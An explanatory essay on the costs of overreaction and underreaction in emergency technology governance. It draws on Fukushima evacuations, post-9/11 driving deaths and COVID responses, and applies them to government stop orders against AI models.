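# Costs of overreaction in emergency technology governance and how to limit them

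## What counts as an overreaction

Emergency technology governance is the use of fast, exceptional powers to restrict a technology that seems to threaten people. Governments have used these powers to ground aircraft, close reactors and halt lines of laboratory research. They keep them because ordinary rule-making takes months or years, and some accidents do most of their damage in days. But using the powers also causes harm, because people lose the benefits of the stopped technology and some turn to worse substitutes. An overreaction is a response whose total harm, as foreseeable at the time, exceeds the harm that decision-makers could expect it to prevent. Doing too little or acting too late can be just as harmful.

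The basic emergency instrument for artificial intelligence is the stop order, a binding instruction to suspend an activity or take a system out of use. It can impose a pause, which is a stop to training, researching, releasing or using a model that is intended to be temporary, or a shutdown, which ends the operation of a running system. How much either achieves depends on who holds the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. Once copies are in circulation, nobody can recall them, and a stop order works only on people who are willing or forced to obey it.

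By late 2026 these are practical matters. A June 2026 order against two AI models has already used such a power, and pending AI bills could affect who may issue the next order. That order may also be rushed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China has made binding international rules close to impossible. It argues that perhaps only a crisis can break the deadlock, because a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the actors who would otherwise veto them. Governments also make bad rules under those conditions. The paper therefore urges them to prepare shutdown protocols, define in advance what would trigger them, and plan how to explain a crisis without spreading panic or blaming the wrong cause.

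### Four forms of overreaction

The simplest form of overreaction is acting on a false alarm. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes the American shark scare of 2001, when vivid pictures of attacks set off a public outcry. Florida passed legislation in response, although no reliable evidence showed that attacks had become more common that summer.

A measure that responds to a real danger can also be an overreaction if it covers too much. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration proposed cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite an estimate that the change would cost each household 86 cents a year in districts of more than a million households, and $163 a year in districts of 101 to 500. The same concentration of arsenic is equally dangerous in either place, so the limit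 may be worth its cost in a large district but not in a small one. The arsenic rule was ordinary regulation, not an emergency measure, but the same reasoning applies to the scope of a stop order, meaning the systems, functions, users and places it covers. If only one function of a hosted model is dangerous, an order that withdraws the whole model also takes away the safe functions, with little added safety to justify the loss to the people who use them.

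A response can also be an overreaction because it is aimed at the wrong target. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that public fear after the attacks of September 11, 2001 helped bring about the Iraq War, at a cost orders of magnitude above that of the attacks, though they grant that fear doesn't fully explain the war. The danger was real, but Iraq had not carried out the attacks. An AI regulator could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by stopping a model when the fault lay in software that a customer had built around it.

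Finally, a response can last too long. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission expected the released radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the accident for a thirty-year halt to new nuclear construction in the United States, during which utilities built coal- and oil-fired plants whose air pollution surely made far more people ill. They probably attribute too much to the accident, since American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier. But no one had to decide that the halt should last thirty years, because no date was set for reconsidering it.

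### The two errors

An authority either acts or does not, and the danger is either there or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Danger real | Danger absent or too small |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority acts in time** | Emergency met | False alarm |
| **Authority fails to act in time** | Missed emergency | Sound restraint |

A false alarm is a decision to act when the feared danger was absent or too small to justify the action. A missed emergency is a failure to act in time when the danger was real.

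The table is useful but slightly misleading, because three of the four forms of overreaction can fall in its top left box, where the danger was real and the authority acted. A reviewer who asks only whether there was a danger will approve an order that covered a hundred times too much, or that ran for years after the danger had gone.

The table also sorts decisions by how things turned out, but the person deciding knows only the probabilities. Suppose a dam has a one-in-ten chance of failing tonight. An official who evacuates the valley below it will raise a false alarm nine times in ten, and may well be right to evacuate every time. So an official can raise a false alarm without overreacting, or miss an emergency without being at fault. How likely an emergency must be to justify acting depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed emergency.

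### Hindsight and the disaster that never came

In the second half of 2021, the four governments of the United Kingdom kept restrictions light and relied on vaccines while new variants of the coronavirus spread. The Omicron variant turned out to be milder than its predecessors. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the approach as carrying an element of risk, with disastrous consequences if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines had been less effective. Even with the milder variant, more than 30,000 people died with Covid-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. Luck can make a decision look better or worse than it was.

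The same caution applies to judging people who acted and then saw nothing happen. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed a handful of Americans, and the government and private employers took costly precautions with the mail. Zeckhauser and Sunstein list this response as an overreaction, but concede that their judgment may be hindsight, since nobody could rule out a larger plot at the time. They respond by looking across dozens of cases, where they see a pattern of excessive responses to vivid but improbable risks. This pattern is limited evidence because they picked the cases as illustrations. A fair test would also include frightening, improbable risks that governments ignored and that then did harm.

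If an authority stops something and no disaster follows, either there was no danger or the stop removed it, and the absence of a disaster does not show which. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as places that faced the same possible danger and did not act, a later technical examination of what was stopped, or a model of what would have happened without the stop.

Estimates based on models are open to dispute. The British inquiry's best-known finding, published in November 2025, is that a mandatory lockdown one week earlier in March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. That number comes from modelling (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) accused the inquiry of passing over peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths at all. Death records can't settle the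 dispute because England did not lock down on March 16.

### Why people and officials overreact

Part of the explanation is what Zeckhauser and Sunstein call probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening, people think about how bad it would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment they cite, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a penalty. For a $20 loss, the median offer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median offers were $7 and $10.

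In 2008, Zeckhauser and Sunstein moved closer to real policy by asking Harvard law students the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students were told the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others 1 in 1,000,000, and some of each also read a gruesome description of the disease. Students who read only the plain wording offered an average of $241 to remove the larger risk and $59 to remove the smaller one, about a fourfold difference for a tenfold difference in risk. Those who read the gruesome description offered $250 and $212. Each group had only 13 to 20 students and the payments were hypothetical, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

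A second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Students said how much they would have to be paid to take an electric shock, and the difference between their demands for a 1% chance of the shock and for a certain shock was not statistically significant. But the average demand was about twice as high for the certain shock, and the test could easily have missed a real difference because the groups were small and a few students named enormous sums. The data do rule out a difference in payment anywhere near the hundredfold difference in probability.

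Outrage seems to work much like fear. In a 1998 study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein discuss, people reacted far more strongly to nuclear waste than to an identical risk from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Outrage affected their reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. A harm from a company's AI system would presumably resemble the waste more than the radon.

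Some apparent overreactions may still be worthwhile. Fear is itself unpleasant, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein accept that a measure that calms people has a benefit even if it barely reduces the risk. They compare it to the reassuring sound of police horses at night. They also suspect that many such measures increase fear, as when a guard at a college door reminds every student of shootings.

Elected officials answer to people like those in these experiments, and they also have motives of their own. The people who demand protection often don't pay for it. Officials can claim credit for acting and can expect blame if they hold back and something goes wrong. For example, the incoming Bush administration immediately suspended the new arsenic limit, but a public outcry quickly led it to reverse itself.

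The political scientist Moshe Maor argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019) that much overreaction is deliberate. Leaders who feel vulnerable to voters choose to do too much, either to follow public opinion or to show that they are more resolute than anyone else. They also choose to do too little when action might bring blame, which can set up a deliberate overreaction later. Maor adds that such policies sometimes work. He is classifying policies, not measuring how often leaders behave this way, but the distinction matters for anyone designing a stop power. Better estimates should reduce overreaction that comes from misjudging the odds, but a minister who overreacts on purpose already has the estimate, so only limits on the power will help.

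### Why governments also do too little

Before a disaster, blame tends to discourage action, because prevention earns so little credit. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in some 3,100 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money that arrived after a disaster but, on average, not for money spent on preparing. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation saved more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. One reason they suggest is that voters can see a relief cheque but not the flood damage that a levee prevented. Voters need not be foolish to respond this way, since someone who cannot tell whether a levee works has little reason to reward spending on it.

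Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defines underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to a rising risk, or no response at all. The psychology that contributes to panic also contributes to underreaction. People who neglect probabilities do too much about unlikely dangers and too little about likely ones. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that people give too little weight to risks when no example comes to mind. This is a problem with a new technology, because its first serious accident has no precedent.

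Ignorance and complacency caused much of Britain's underreaction to COVID-19 in early 2020. Officials had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread, and the health department assured ministers that the country was well prepared. Sometimes underreaction is wilful. In *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, Pozen and Scheppele (2020) coined the term "executive underreach" for cases where leaders see a serious threat coming, know what might avert it, have the power to try, and refuse. They exclude honest attempts that fail.

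A government can overreact and underreact within the same year. *States of Emergency, Simultaneous Overreach and Underreach and the COVID-19 Pan(dem)ic* (Steuer, 2023) describes how Slovakia did both. In March 2020 the country declared a state of emergency and forced people returning from abroad into state quarantine centres, a practice that the constitutional court later struck down unanimously. In June a new government lifted nearly every restriction, even mild ones such as social distancing, without a credible explanation. It did little over the summer to prepare hospitals or schools for another wave. Cases rose exponentially, and the government declared another state of emergency on October 1. The prime minister then pushed through mandatory testing of the whole population against expert advice, promising that the tests alone would defeat the virus. Schools stayed closed while religious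 gatherings were allowed.

Steuer uses overreach and underreach to describe how leaders use their powers and whether they can justify that use. Steuer did not weigh costs against benefits, so some of these measures might prove worthwhile if someone did. But that would be hard to work out because the cabinet left so many of its reasons unrecorded. It declared the first emergency with only an oral justification, and recorded no reasons for extending it, ending it or declaring it again in October. Written arguments of any length appeared only in January 2021, after a change in the law required parliament's consent for longer extensions. The first request ran to two pages, the second to six and the third to eleven.

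## Counting the harm a response does: the Fukushima evacuations

To judge an emergency measure, a planner has to estimate the harm it will do and the harm it will prevent, both in the same unit. Counting deaths, the obvious choice, works badly when the two harms strike different people at different times, because it treats all deaths as equal. After a nuclear accident, for example, a frail woman of 90 may die within days of leaving her nursing home, while radiation may give a woman of 20 a cancer that kills her at 70.

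Loss of life expectancy takes account of the difference. It is the total time a risk is expected to take from the lives of everyone exposed to it. Researchers often state it in person-days. A loss of 100 person-days could mean that 100 people each lose a day, or that one person loses 100 days. The unit leaves out illness, grief and lost homes. It also counts a day in a nursing-home bed the same as a day at age 20, which some people will object to. But researchers were able to use it to compare radiation directly with evacuation after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan.

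### The evacuation orders

On March 11, 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled three of the plant's reactors. Oka (2020), in *Appraisal of the Measures to Avert Health Risks*, gives the times of the orders that followed. At 21:23 that evening the government ordered everyone within 3 km of the plant to leave. It widened the zone to 10 km at 5:44 the next morning and to 20 km at 18:25. On March 15 it told people living between 20 and 30 km away to shelter indoors, and on March 25 it advised them to leave voluntarily. On April 22 it ordered people in other areas to move out within about a month, because they could expect a radiation dose above 20 millisieverts (mSv) in a year. Natural background radiation gives most people two or three mSv a year.

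Callen and McKenna, in *Saving Lives and Preventing Injuries from Unjustified Protective Actions*, estimate about 80,000 people within 20 km of the plant, 60,000 between 20 and 30 km, and 10,000 in the areas added in April. About 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the first evacuations, from causes such as hypothermia, dehydration and the worsening of existing illness. Some shelters refused patients until someone had checked them for contamination, although contaminated skin or clothing posed no serious danger to anyone outside the plant.

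The nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma were between 20 and 30 km from the plant, where the government had ordered people to stay indoors, but all of them evacuated within two weeks. Their managers feared radiation and further explosions, and the homes were running out of food, fuel and medicine. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) attributes part of the shortage to the government's instructions, which disrupted hospitals, clinics and care services across the area. The orders therefore probably contributed to the evacuation of people the government had told to stay.

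### Measuring both harms in days of life

Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, considered four cases for 191 residents and 184 staff of three of these homes. In the first, which is close to what happened, everyone leaves on March 22. In the second, everyone leaves on June 20, when local hospitals were admitting patients again and the receiving homes could have prepared. In the other two, nobody leaves, and everyone receives 20 mSv in the first year in one case and 100 mSv in the other. Those doses are the ends of the range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most governments follow, recommends for emergencies.

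To estimate the harm from evacuation, the researchers drew survival curves, which show the share of a group still alive after each number of days. Before the disaster, the curve for the three homes fell by about 0.03 percentage points a day. In the 90 days afterwards, it fell by 0.24 points a day, eight times as fast. The curve for two homes in the nearby city of Soma that did not evacuate fell by 0.036 points a day before the disaster and 0.088 afterwards, about two and a half times as fast, which suggests that the disaster itself killed some people. All these figures allow for differences in age, sex and need for care.

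The area under a survival curve is the average length of life remaining, so the area between the curves from before and after the disaster is the life lost:

loss of life expectancy = ∫ [S_before(t) − S_after(t)] dt

where S(t) is the share still alive after t days. Murakami and colleagues calculated this separately for 16 groups and multiplied by the number of residents in each. Women in their eighties with low or moderate care needs, who made up 50 of the 191 residents, lost an average of 53 days. The total was about 11,000 person-days, or two months per resident. The same calculation with the survival curves from Soma gives 880 person-days, so that much of the total may come from the shock of the disaster.

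The researchers estimated that staying for another 90 days would have exposed residents to an extra 0.40 mSv of radiation and staff to an extra 0.58 mSv. They used cancer deaths among survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to estimate the added risk at each age. For a 20-year-old woman on the staff, the added chance of a fatal cancer was about 4 in 100,000. Such a death would shorten her life by about 16 years, so her average loss was a quarter of a day. An 80-year-old woman would lose about six minutes on average, mainly because she would probably die of something else before a cancer could develop.

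| Case | Residents' loss from evacuation | Residents' loss from radiation | Staff's loss from radiation | Total loss from radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on March 22 | 11,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Leave on June 20 | Not estimated | 1.7 | 26 | 27 |
| Stay, 20 mSv | No evacuation | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Stay, 100 mSv | No evacuation | 530 | 5,300 | 5,800 |

Leaving in March instead of June spared residents and staff 27 person-days of radiation harm but caused the residents around 10,000 person-days of harm. Modelling choices cannot explain so wide a gap, and the main ones narrowed it. For example, the researchers counted only the steep rise in deaths over the first 90 days, although death rates remained above their earlier level afterwards.

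Leaving early harmed the residents, and almost all of the benefit went to the staff. Nobody measured how evacuation affected the staff's health, so it isn't clear that they gained overall.

### Would a slower evacuation have been safer?

The table's figure of 27 person-days lost in a slow evacuation covers radiation alone, so it can't be compared directly with the 11,000 for a fast one. Murakami and colleagues did not estimate how many residents would have died in a June evacuation or while waiting for it. They did show that waiting would have caused very little loss from radiation. If waiting had reduced the other losses by even 1%, it would have been the better choice.

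There are good reasons to expect a larger reduction than that. Nomura and colleagues followed 715 people who had lived in five Minamisoma homes within the previous five years, including 328 who were there on the day of the earthquake. The death rate after the earthquake was 2.7 times the rate before it. The first move was about twice as deadly as later moves, and distance made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that people died more from the abrupt loss of their usual care than from the journey, though the first move may have been deadlier only because the frailest residents died first. Three of the homes were evacuated without government help. Their residents arrived to find thin floor mattresses and went three days without medical supplies.

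The five homes are too few, and differed in too many ways, to show how many lives preparation would have saved. At one home the death rate did not rise. It had kept its food and heating going, found suitable vehicles, received government help and moved its residents only once. Another home had nearly all the same advantages, but its death rate almost quadrupled. Its residents were sicker, and gaps in its records make its earlier death rate uncertain.

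Careful transport alone was probably not enough to protect patients. Igarashi, Tagami and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals*, followed 97 patients who came to a hospital about 100 km west of the plant by ambulance, or by bus with a doctor on board. None died on the way, but 41 of the 86 they could trace had died by the end of 2011. Their median age was 86 and most could not eat by mouth, so many would have died that year anyway, and the study had no comparison group of similar patients who stayed put. Leppold, Tanimoto and Tsubokura (2016), in *Public health after a nuclear disaster*, report a later study that had a comparison group. Among 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities, those who evacuated were 3.4 times as likely to die by 2013 as those who did not, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.7 to 6.8 times.

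### Comparing the cost with the life gained

Counting person-days can show that a measure does more harm than good, but not whether a measure that does save life is worth the money. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues developed the J-value, or judgement value, as one attempt to answer that question. It is the cost of a safety measure divided by the maximum that people should be willing to pay for the extra life it brings. A measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much.

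Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, start from an index of the quality of life, Q = G^(1−ε) × X. Here G is average annual income, X is average remaining life expectancy, and ε describes how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they grow richer. A safety measure lowers G a little and raises X a little. The two changes cancel out when each person pays

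maximum yearly payment = G / (1 − ε) × δX / X

where δX is the gain in life expectancy. Dividing the actual yearly cost per person, δĜ, by this maximum gives

J = (1 − ε) × (X / G) × (δĜ / δX)

Thomas and Waddington set ε at 0.91, which means that people should accept an 11% cut in income for a 1% longer life. They give the example of a chemical plant beside a town of 10,000 people, where an accident that would kill 100 is expected once in a thousand years. A protection system would make the accident a hundred times less likely for 25 years. It would cost about £34 per person per year and add 2.75 days to the average life. With an average income of £29,008 and 41.64 years of life remaining, the formula gives a maximum payment of about £58. J is therefore 0.58, so the system is worth buying.

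In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) applied the method to long-term relocation, which is a different decision from evacuating in the first days. The Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and another 220,000 after 1990. By the J-value, relocation was justified for between 26% and 62% of the first group and for nobody in the second. It was not justified for the 160,000 people who left the Fukushima area for the long term. According to the University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, relocation at Chernobyl was worthwhile for people who would have lost nine months of life or more by staying. The 900 people most at risk in the second group would have lost three months, less than the four and a half months the average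 Londoner loses to air pollution.

The same findings are evidence against doing too little. At least 30,000 people around Chernobyl needed to move, and each would have lost nine months of life or more if the government had refused to relocate anyone.

In *Review of the J-value literature*, Spackman (2009) assessed an early version of the formula for Britain's safety regulator. Spackman objected that it rests on many assumptions about what people want, with little evidence for them, and hides those assumptions inside a single number. The formula also ignores non-fatal illness and injuries. Thomas and Waddington reply that they have since tested the method against data from many countries, and that Britain's official figure for the value of preventing a death came from a 1997 survey of only 167 people.

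The value of ε matters more than that exchange might suggest, because raising it from 0.91 to 0.95 cuts every J-value by almost half. Spackman cites strong evidence that the true figure is above 1, where the formula stops making sense. Some results are still fairly safe. The people most at risk in Chernobyl's second relocation stood to lose a third of the threshold amount, so if moving them cost as much per person, ε would have to be about 0.97 for relocating even them to make sense. The result for the first relocation is much less certain, as the range of 26% to 62% suggests.

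A measure can also become poor value within weeks. Oka reports that in March 2011, Japan's ban on contaminated vegetables from Fukushima cost 8 million yen for each year of life it saved. By May it cost 100 million yen, because the average level of radioactive caesium in the banned vegetables had fallen by more than 95%.

### Planning the comparison in advance

Nobody can work through these calculations on the night of an accident. Callen and McKenna, two specialists in nuclear emergencies, propose a method called COMPARE that moves most of the work to the planning stage. Planners use the same three colours to rate radiation and the measures that protect against it: red (possibly dangerous to health), orange (a health concern) and green (safe). Moving elderly people who need medical support is red, even when they get that support. Displacing the general population is orange, because it leads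 to heart disease, alcohol abuse and depression over time. Iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland, are green.

The basic rule is that a protective measure should not be more dangerous than the hazard it averts. Officials apply it first when instruments at the plant show severe fuel damage, since some measures only work if people take them before a release. They apply it again after a release, when they can measure where the radioactive material has landed. Callen and McKenna ask for best estimates at both points. A deliberately pessimistic estimate of the radiation pushes officials towards measures that do more harm, even though it may look cautious.

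In Callen and McKenna's worked example, everyone within 3 km evacuates at once and takes iodine. People between 3 and 15 km prepare to shelter, and go indoors and take iodine if a release occurs. People between 15 and 30 km only take iodine. Teams then measure radiation out to 100 km and evacuate the places where people would receive more than 100 mSv in a year. Planners can also redraw a boundary to leave out a hospital or nursing home. Callen and McKenna estimate that this plan would have displaced about 18,000 people at Fukushima, compared with 140,000 in the actual emergency. The estimate is rough because they calculated two-thirds of it from the size of an area on a map. They also say others should test the method in exercises before anyone adopts it.

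The plan does not favour delay close to the reactor, where radiation could cause serious injury within hours or days and waiting to prepare would risk a missed emergency. Callen and McKenna note that the real evacuation prevented large thyroid doses to some infants within a few kilometres, though they think iodine tablets could have done the same.

### How far the findings reach

The doses in Murakami's study are the ones that people would actually have received. In mid-March nobody knew what those would be, because the reactors were still unstable and the next release could have been much larger. Murakami and colleagues say they do not blame the homes for leaving. By their figures, staying would have been as harmful as the evacuation if everyone in the homes had received about 170 mSv. For the largest release that Callen and McKenna think reasonable to plan for, they expect doses above 100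 mSv only in small patches beyond 15 km. So for homes at 20 to 30 km, waiting was a sound choice even with the reactors out of control, provided that someone could bring in food, medicine and staff. Without them, leaving may well have been better.

That shifts much of the blame to the planning. Experts had known since Chernobyl that evacuation harms health, though nobody had measured how much. In a 2006 survey that Nomura and colleagues cite, 54 of the 59 municipalities in Fukushima prefecture said they had evacuation strategies for elderly people. These strategies included support at the places that would receive them.

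The results for nursing homes do not apply to everyone else. Callen and McKenna cite studies of 60 American evacuations involving 15 million people, in which five people died. Radiation also harms the young more. Oka estimates that each millisievert shortens life by an average of more than a day for a child under ten and about two and a half hours for a person over fifty. A family with small children therefore had much more to gain by leaving than nursing home residents did, and faced much less risk from the move.

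Many regulators assume that any radiation dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Callen and McKenna reject this linear no-threshold model, and their proposals partly depend on rejecting it. The dispute hardly matters for the nursing homes, because even if radiation were ten times as harmful as Murakami and colleagues assumed, the 27 person-days would become 270, still far below 11,000.

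Across the whole population, the radiation dose that the evacuation averted could matter a great deal. Yasuda (2023), in *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, takes the largest averted dose, about 50 mSv, and applies the ICRP's standard risk figure to get a 1 in 364 chance of cancer. If all 80,000 people inside 20 km had avoided that dose, the evacuation would have prevented about 220 cancers. The true number must be much lower, since 50 mSv was the maximum, and the ICRP warns against multiplying tiny risks by large populations. But Callen and McKenna estimate that the evacuation caused a little over 250 deaths among the elderly, so the number of cancers prevented and the number of deaths caused are not obviously far apart.

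The death toll from the evacuations is disputed. Local authorities in the prefecture attributed more than 1,700 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, mainly the strain of life as an evacuee. Callen and McKenna doubt such totals because death rates before and after the evacuations do not support them.

### Changes in official guidance

Japan rewrote its guidelines for nuclear emergencies after the accident. Under the new guidelines, as Yasuda described them in 2023, people within 5 km of a plant should evacuate immediately when a serious accident begins. Those between 5 and 30 km should expect to shelter first, depending on the state of the plant. After a release, officials use radiation measurements to decide on further steps, including steps beyond 30 km. These guidelines are much closer to the COMPARE plan than to the orders of March 2011.

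Yasuda objects that the rules still depend on distance and the reactor's condition, not on the patient's condition. As long as a hospital can keep treating its patients, Yasuda would keep them there and seal the windows, even if the radiation risk is high. If treatment is failing but the radiation risk is low, the government should send in staff and supplies. Yasuda would move everyone when the hospital can't cope and the radiation risk is high. Nurses and doctors would have to accept some radiation under this plan, and Yasuda admits that some would refuse.

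The ICRP has long held that a protective measure must do more good than harm. Yet Callen and McKenna point out that, in its message to Japan ten days into the accident, the ICRP recommended dose levels without mentioning this principle. They make a similar complaint about the 2017 guide from the United States Environmental Protection Agency, which sets doses for evacuation without counting the deaths and injuries that evacuation can cause.

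### An inventory for an AI stop order

Regulators could copy a simple tool from the hospital that Igarashi and colleagues studied. Two days after the earthquake, its staff knew how long each of their supplies would last: food three days, oxygen four, injectable drugs and blood tests seven, and generator fuel twelve. They then postponed planned operations and discharged patients who could safely go home.

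Before ordering an AI system to stop, an authority needs a similar list of who depends on the system, what they use it for and how soon losing it would harm them. The entries below are invented examples.

| Time after the stop | Who depends on the system, and for what | What should be ready |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Emergency call handlers who use it to translate; a company whose AI agent is halfway through changing customer records | Interpreters on call; a way to finish or undo the changes |
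| One day | A hospital ward that uses it to prepare handover notes; a blind person who uses it to read medicine labels | Extra staff for the next shift; another reading tool, already installed |
| One week | A payroll office; a security team that uses it to find and repair software flaws | A manual procedure that staff have practised; another tool or outside specialists |

Each line also needs the number of people affected and an estimate of the harm to each of them, in the same unit the authority uses for the danger. The authority should estimate the harm from leaving the system running over the same hour, day and week, because a delay that protects the ward may be intolerable if the danger is growing quickly.

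Averages will hide the users who would be harmed most. Most people could do without a chatbot for a week, just as most people around Fukushima could drive away. The list should therefore have separate lines for small groups who would suffer badly, and the authority may want to exempt them or give them more time.

The company that runs a hosted model can't write this list alone, because it can see which businesses hold accounts but often not the patients or call handlers those businesses serve. Hospitals, utilities and public agencies would have to report their own dependence in advance and update their reports as their use changes. They should also ask their suppliers about theirs, since a care home that uses no AI may still run out of medicine if its pharmacy's ordering system stops.

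## Counting the harm that moves elsewhere

An inventory of who depends on a system records what people would lose if it stopped. The next step is to ask what they would do instead. Some would go without, but others would switch to a substitute, which may be more dangerous than what they gave up. Displaced harm is the harm caused by this switching.

Authorities easily overlook displaced harm because it appears in another agency's statistics. If a traveller avoids a plane and dies in a car, the police record a road accident, and nobody connects it with aviation. Researchers have looked for displaced harm in natural experiments, events that suddenly change conditions for some people but not others.

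### Road deaths after September 11, 2001

Americans flew much less after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airline passengers covered 20% fewer miles in October than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, asked how many people drove instead and died. No records show who swapped a flight for a drive, so he looked at the total distance people drove. Before the attacks, the distance driven on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, was about 1% higher than a year earlier. In the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2% higher, and a year after the attacks the extra growth had gone.

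To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer averaged the fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, a period when the numbers barely changed from year to year. He added nine a month because early 2001 had run slightly above that average. The actual number was higher than this baseline in each of the 12 months from October 2001. The excess came to 1,505 crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

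Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, mention their separate regression study of the same question. They used deaths in commercial vehicles to control for the weather, the economy and road conditions, which affect truck drivers, while a fear of flying does not. They estimated the toll at 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001, and possibly 2,300 in all.

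These estimates are further apart than they look, and the choice of method changes the result by a factor of three. For October to December 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives roughly 340 deaths and the economists' method gives about 980. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) gives a third estimate of 1,018. For that figure, the transport researchers Sivak and Flannagan projected from earlier months of 2000 and 2001 instead of using a five-year average.

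Sivak and Flannagan also doubted that most of the extra deaths came from people driving instead of flying. Traffic on rural interstates was 4% higher than they expected, but deaths there were only 1% higher. Local roads accounted for 45% of the extra deaths, and pedestrians and cyclists for a disproportionate share. A switch from flights to long drives seems unlikely to have caused most of those deaths.

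Even on the economists' figures, extra driving accounts for only about 185 of the 327 deaths a month. Stress may explain some of the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes work by Alexander Rothman and colleagues, who compared regions and found that road deaths rose only in the Northeast, closest to the attack on New York. In state-by-state figures, however, deaths also rose in much of the Midwest. Still, deaths per mile driven rose by about 4% nationally and 11% in the Northeast, as one would expect if people were driving worse.

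The timing also fits Gigerenzer's account poorly. Excess fatal crashes rose from about 106 a month in late 2001 to 132 a month from January to September 2002, although the extra traffic on rural interstates was shrinking by then. Switching from flying to driving probably killed hundreds of people and may have killed more than a thousand, but it is unlikely to explain all 1,595 deaths.

### Separating fear from policy

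No official told Americans to drive instead of fly in late 2001. Much of the switching came from fear and would have happened whatever the government did. An authority should count only the displacement that its own measure causes, but in this case that is hard to separate from the displacement caused by fear.

Blalock and colleagues found a case in which they could separate the effect of new security screening from the effect of fear. Before the September 11 attacks, airports screened only 5% of checked bags. A law of November 2001 required them to screen every checked bag for explosives by the end of 2002, and airports started on different dates. Fear of flying affected the whole country, but during the rollout only some airports had the new queues. The economists compared the change in passenger numbers at airports that had started with the change at airports that had not. As a check,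 they looked at passengers changing planes, who took the same flights but did not have to go through screening again.

Screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of less than 500 miles from those airports, where driving is easiest, the fall was about 16%. Screening had no measurable effect on connecting passengers, fares or the number of flights. Replacing private staff with government staff at the checkpoints for passengers and hand luggage had no clear effect on how many people flew.

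The economists then estimated, very roughly by their own account, that there were about 129 extra road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. A 6% fall meant 3.2 million fewer trips, with an average of 2.7 boardings each, and their earlier study had linked every million lost boardings to 15 extra road deaths (3.2 × 2.7 × 15 is about 129).

That number is probably too high. It applies the 6% fall to every passenger in the quarter, although 33 of the 50 busiest airports started screening only in the last six weeks of the quarter. The figure of 15 deaths per million boardings is also doubtful, because it may include deaths from stress and other causes that a baggage queue would not produce. If extra driving explains only 185 in every 327 of those deaths, the estimate falls from 129 to 73. Screening may still have been worthwhile, since a bomb on one full airliner could kill more people than either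 estimate, but it had to save more lives to make up for the road deaths.

An authority could make a similar estimate before it acts. Blalock and colleagues checked their result by supposing that screening added 30 minutes to a typical journey. Travellers valued an hour at about $25, so the delay made a trip costing $330 in fares and time 3.8% more expensive. Earlier research suggested that a 1% rise in the cost of flying cuts demand by at least 1.6%, which gives a fall of about 6%. A 15-minute delay would cause half that fall. By the end of 2003, seven airports had machines that scanned bags out of sight after check-in without delaying passengers, so these airports could look for bombs without giving travellers a new reason to drive.

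### Japan's reactor closures

The evacuations after the Fukushima accident affected people near one plant, but the reactor closures that followed affected everyone in Japan who paid an electricity bill. Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of the country's electricity. Within 14 months of the accident, nuclear generation had stopped completely, and power companies replaced it by burning more imported coal, gas and oil.

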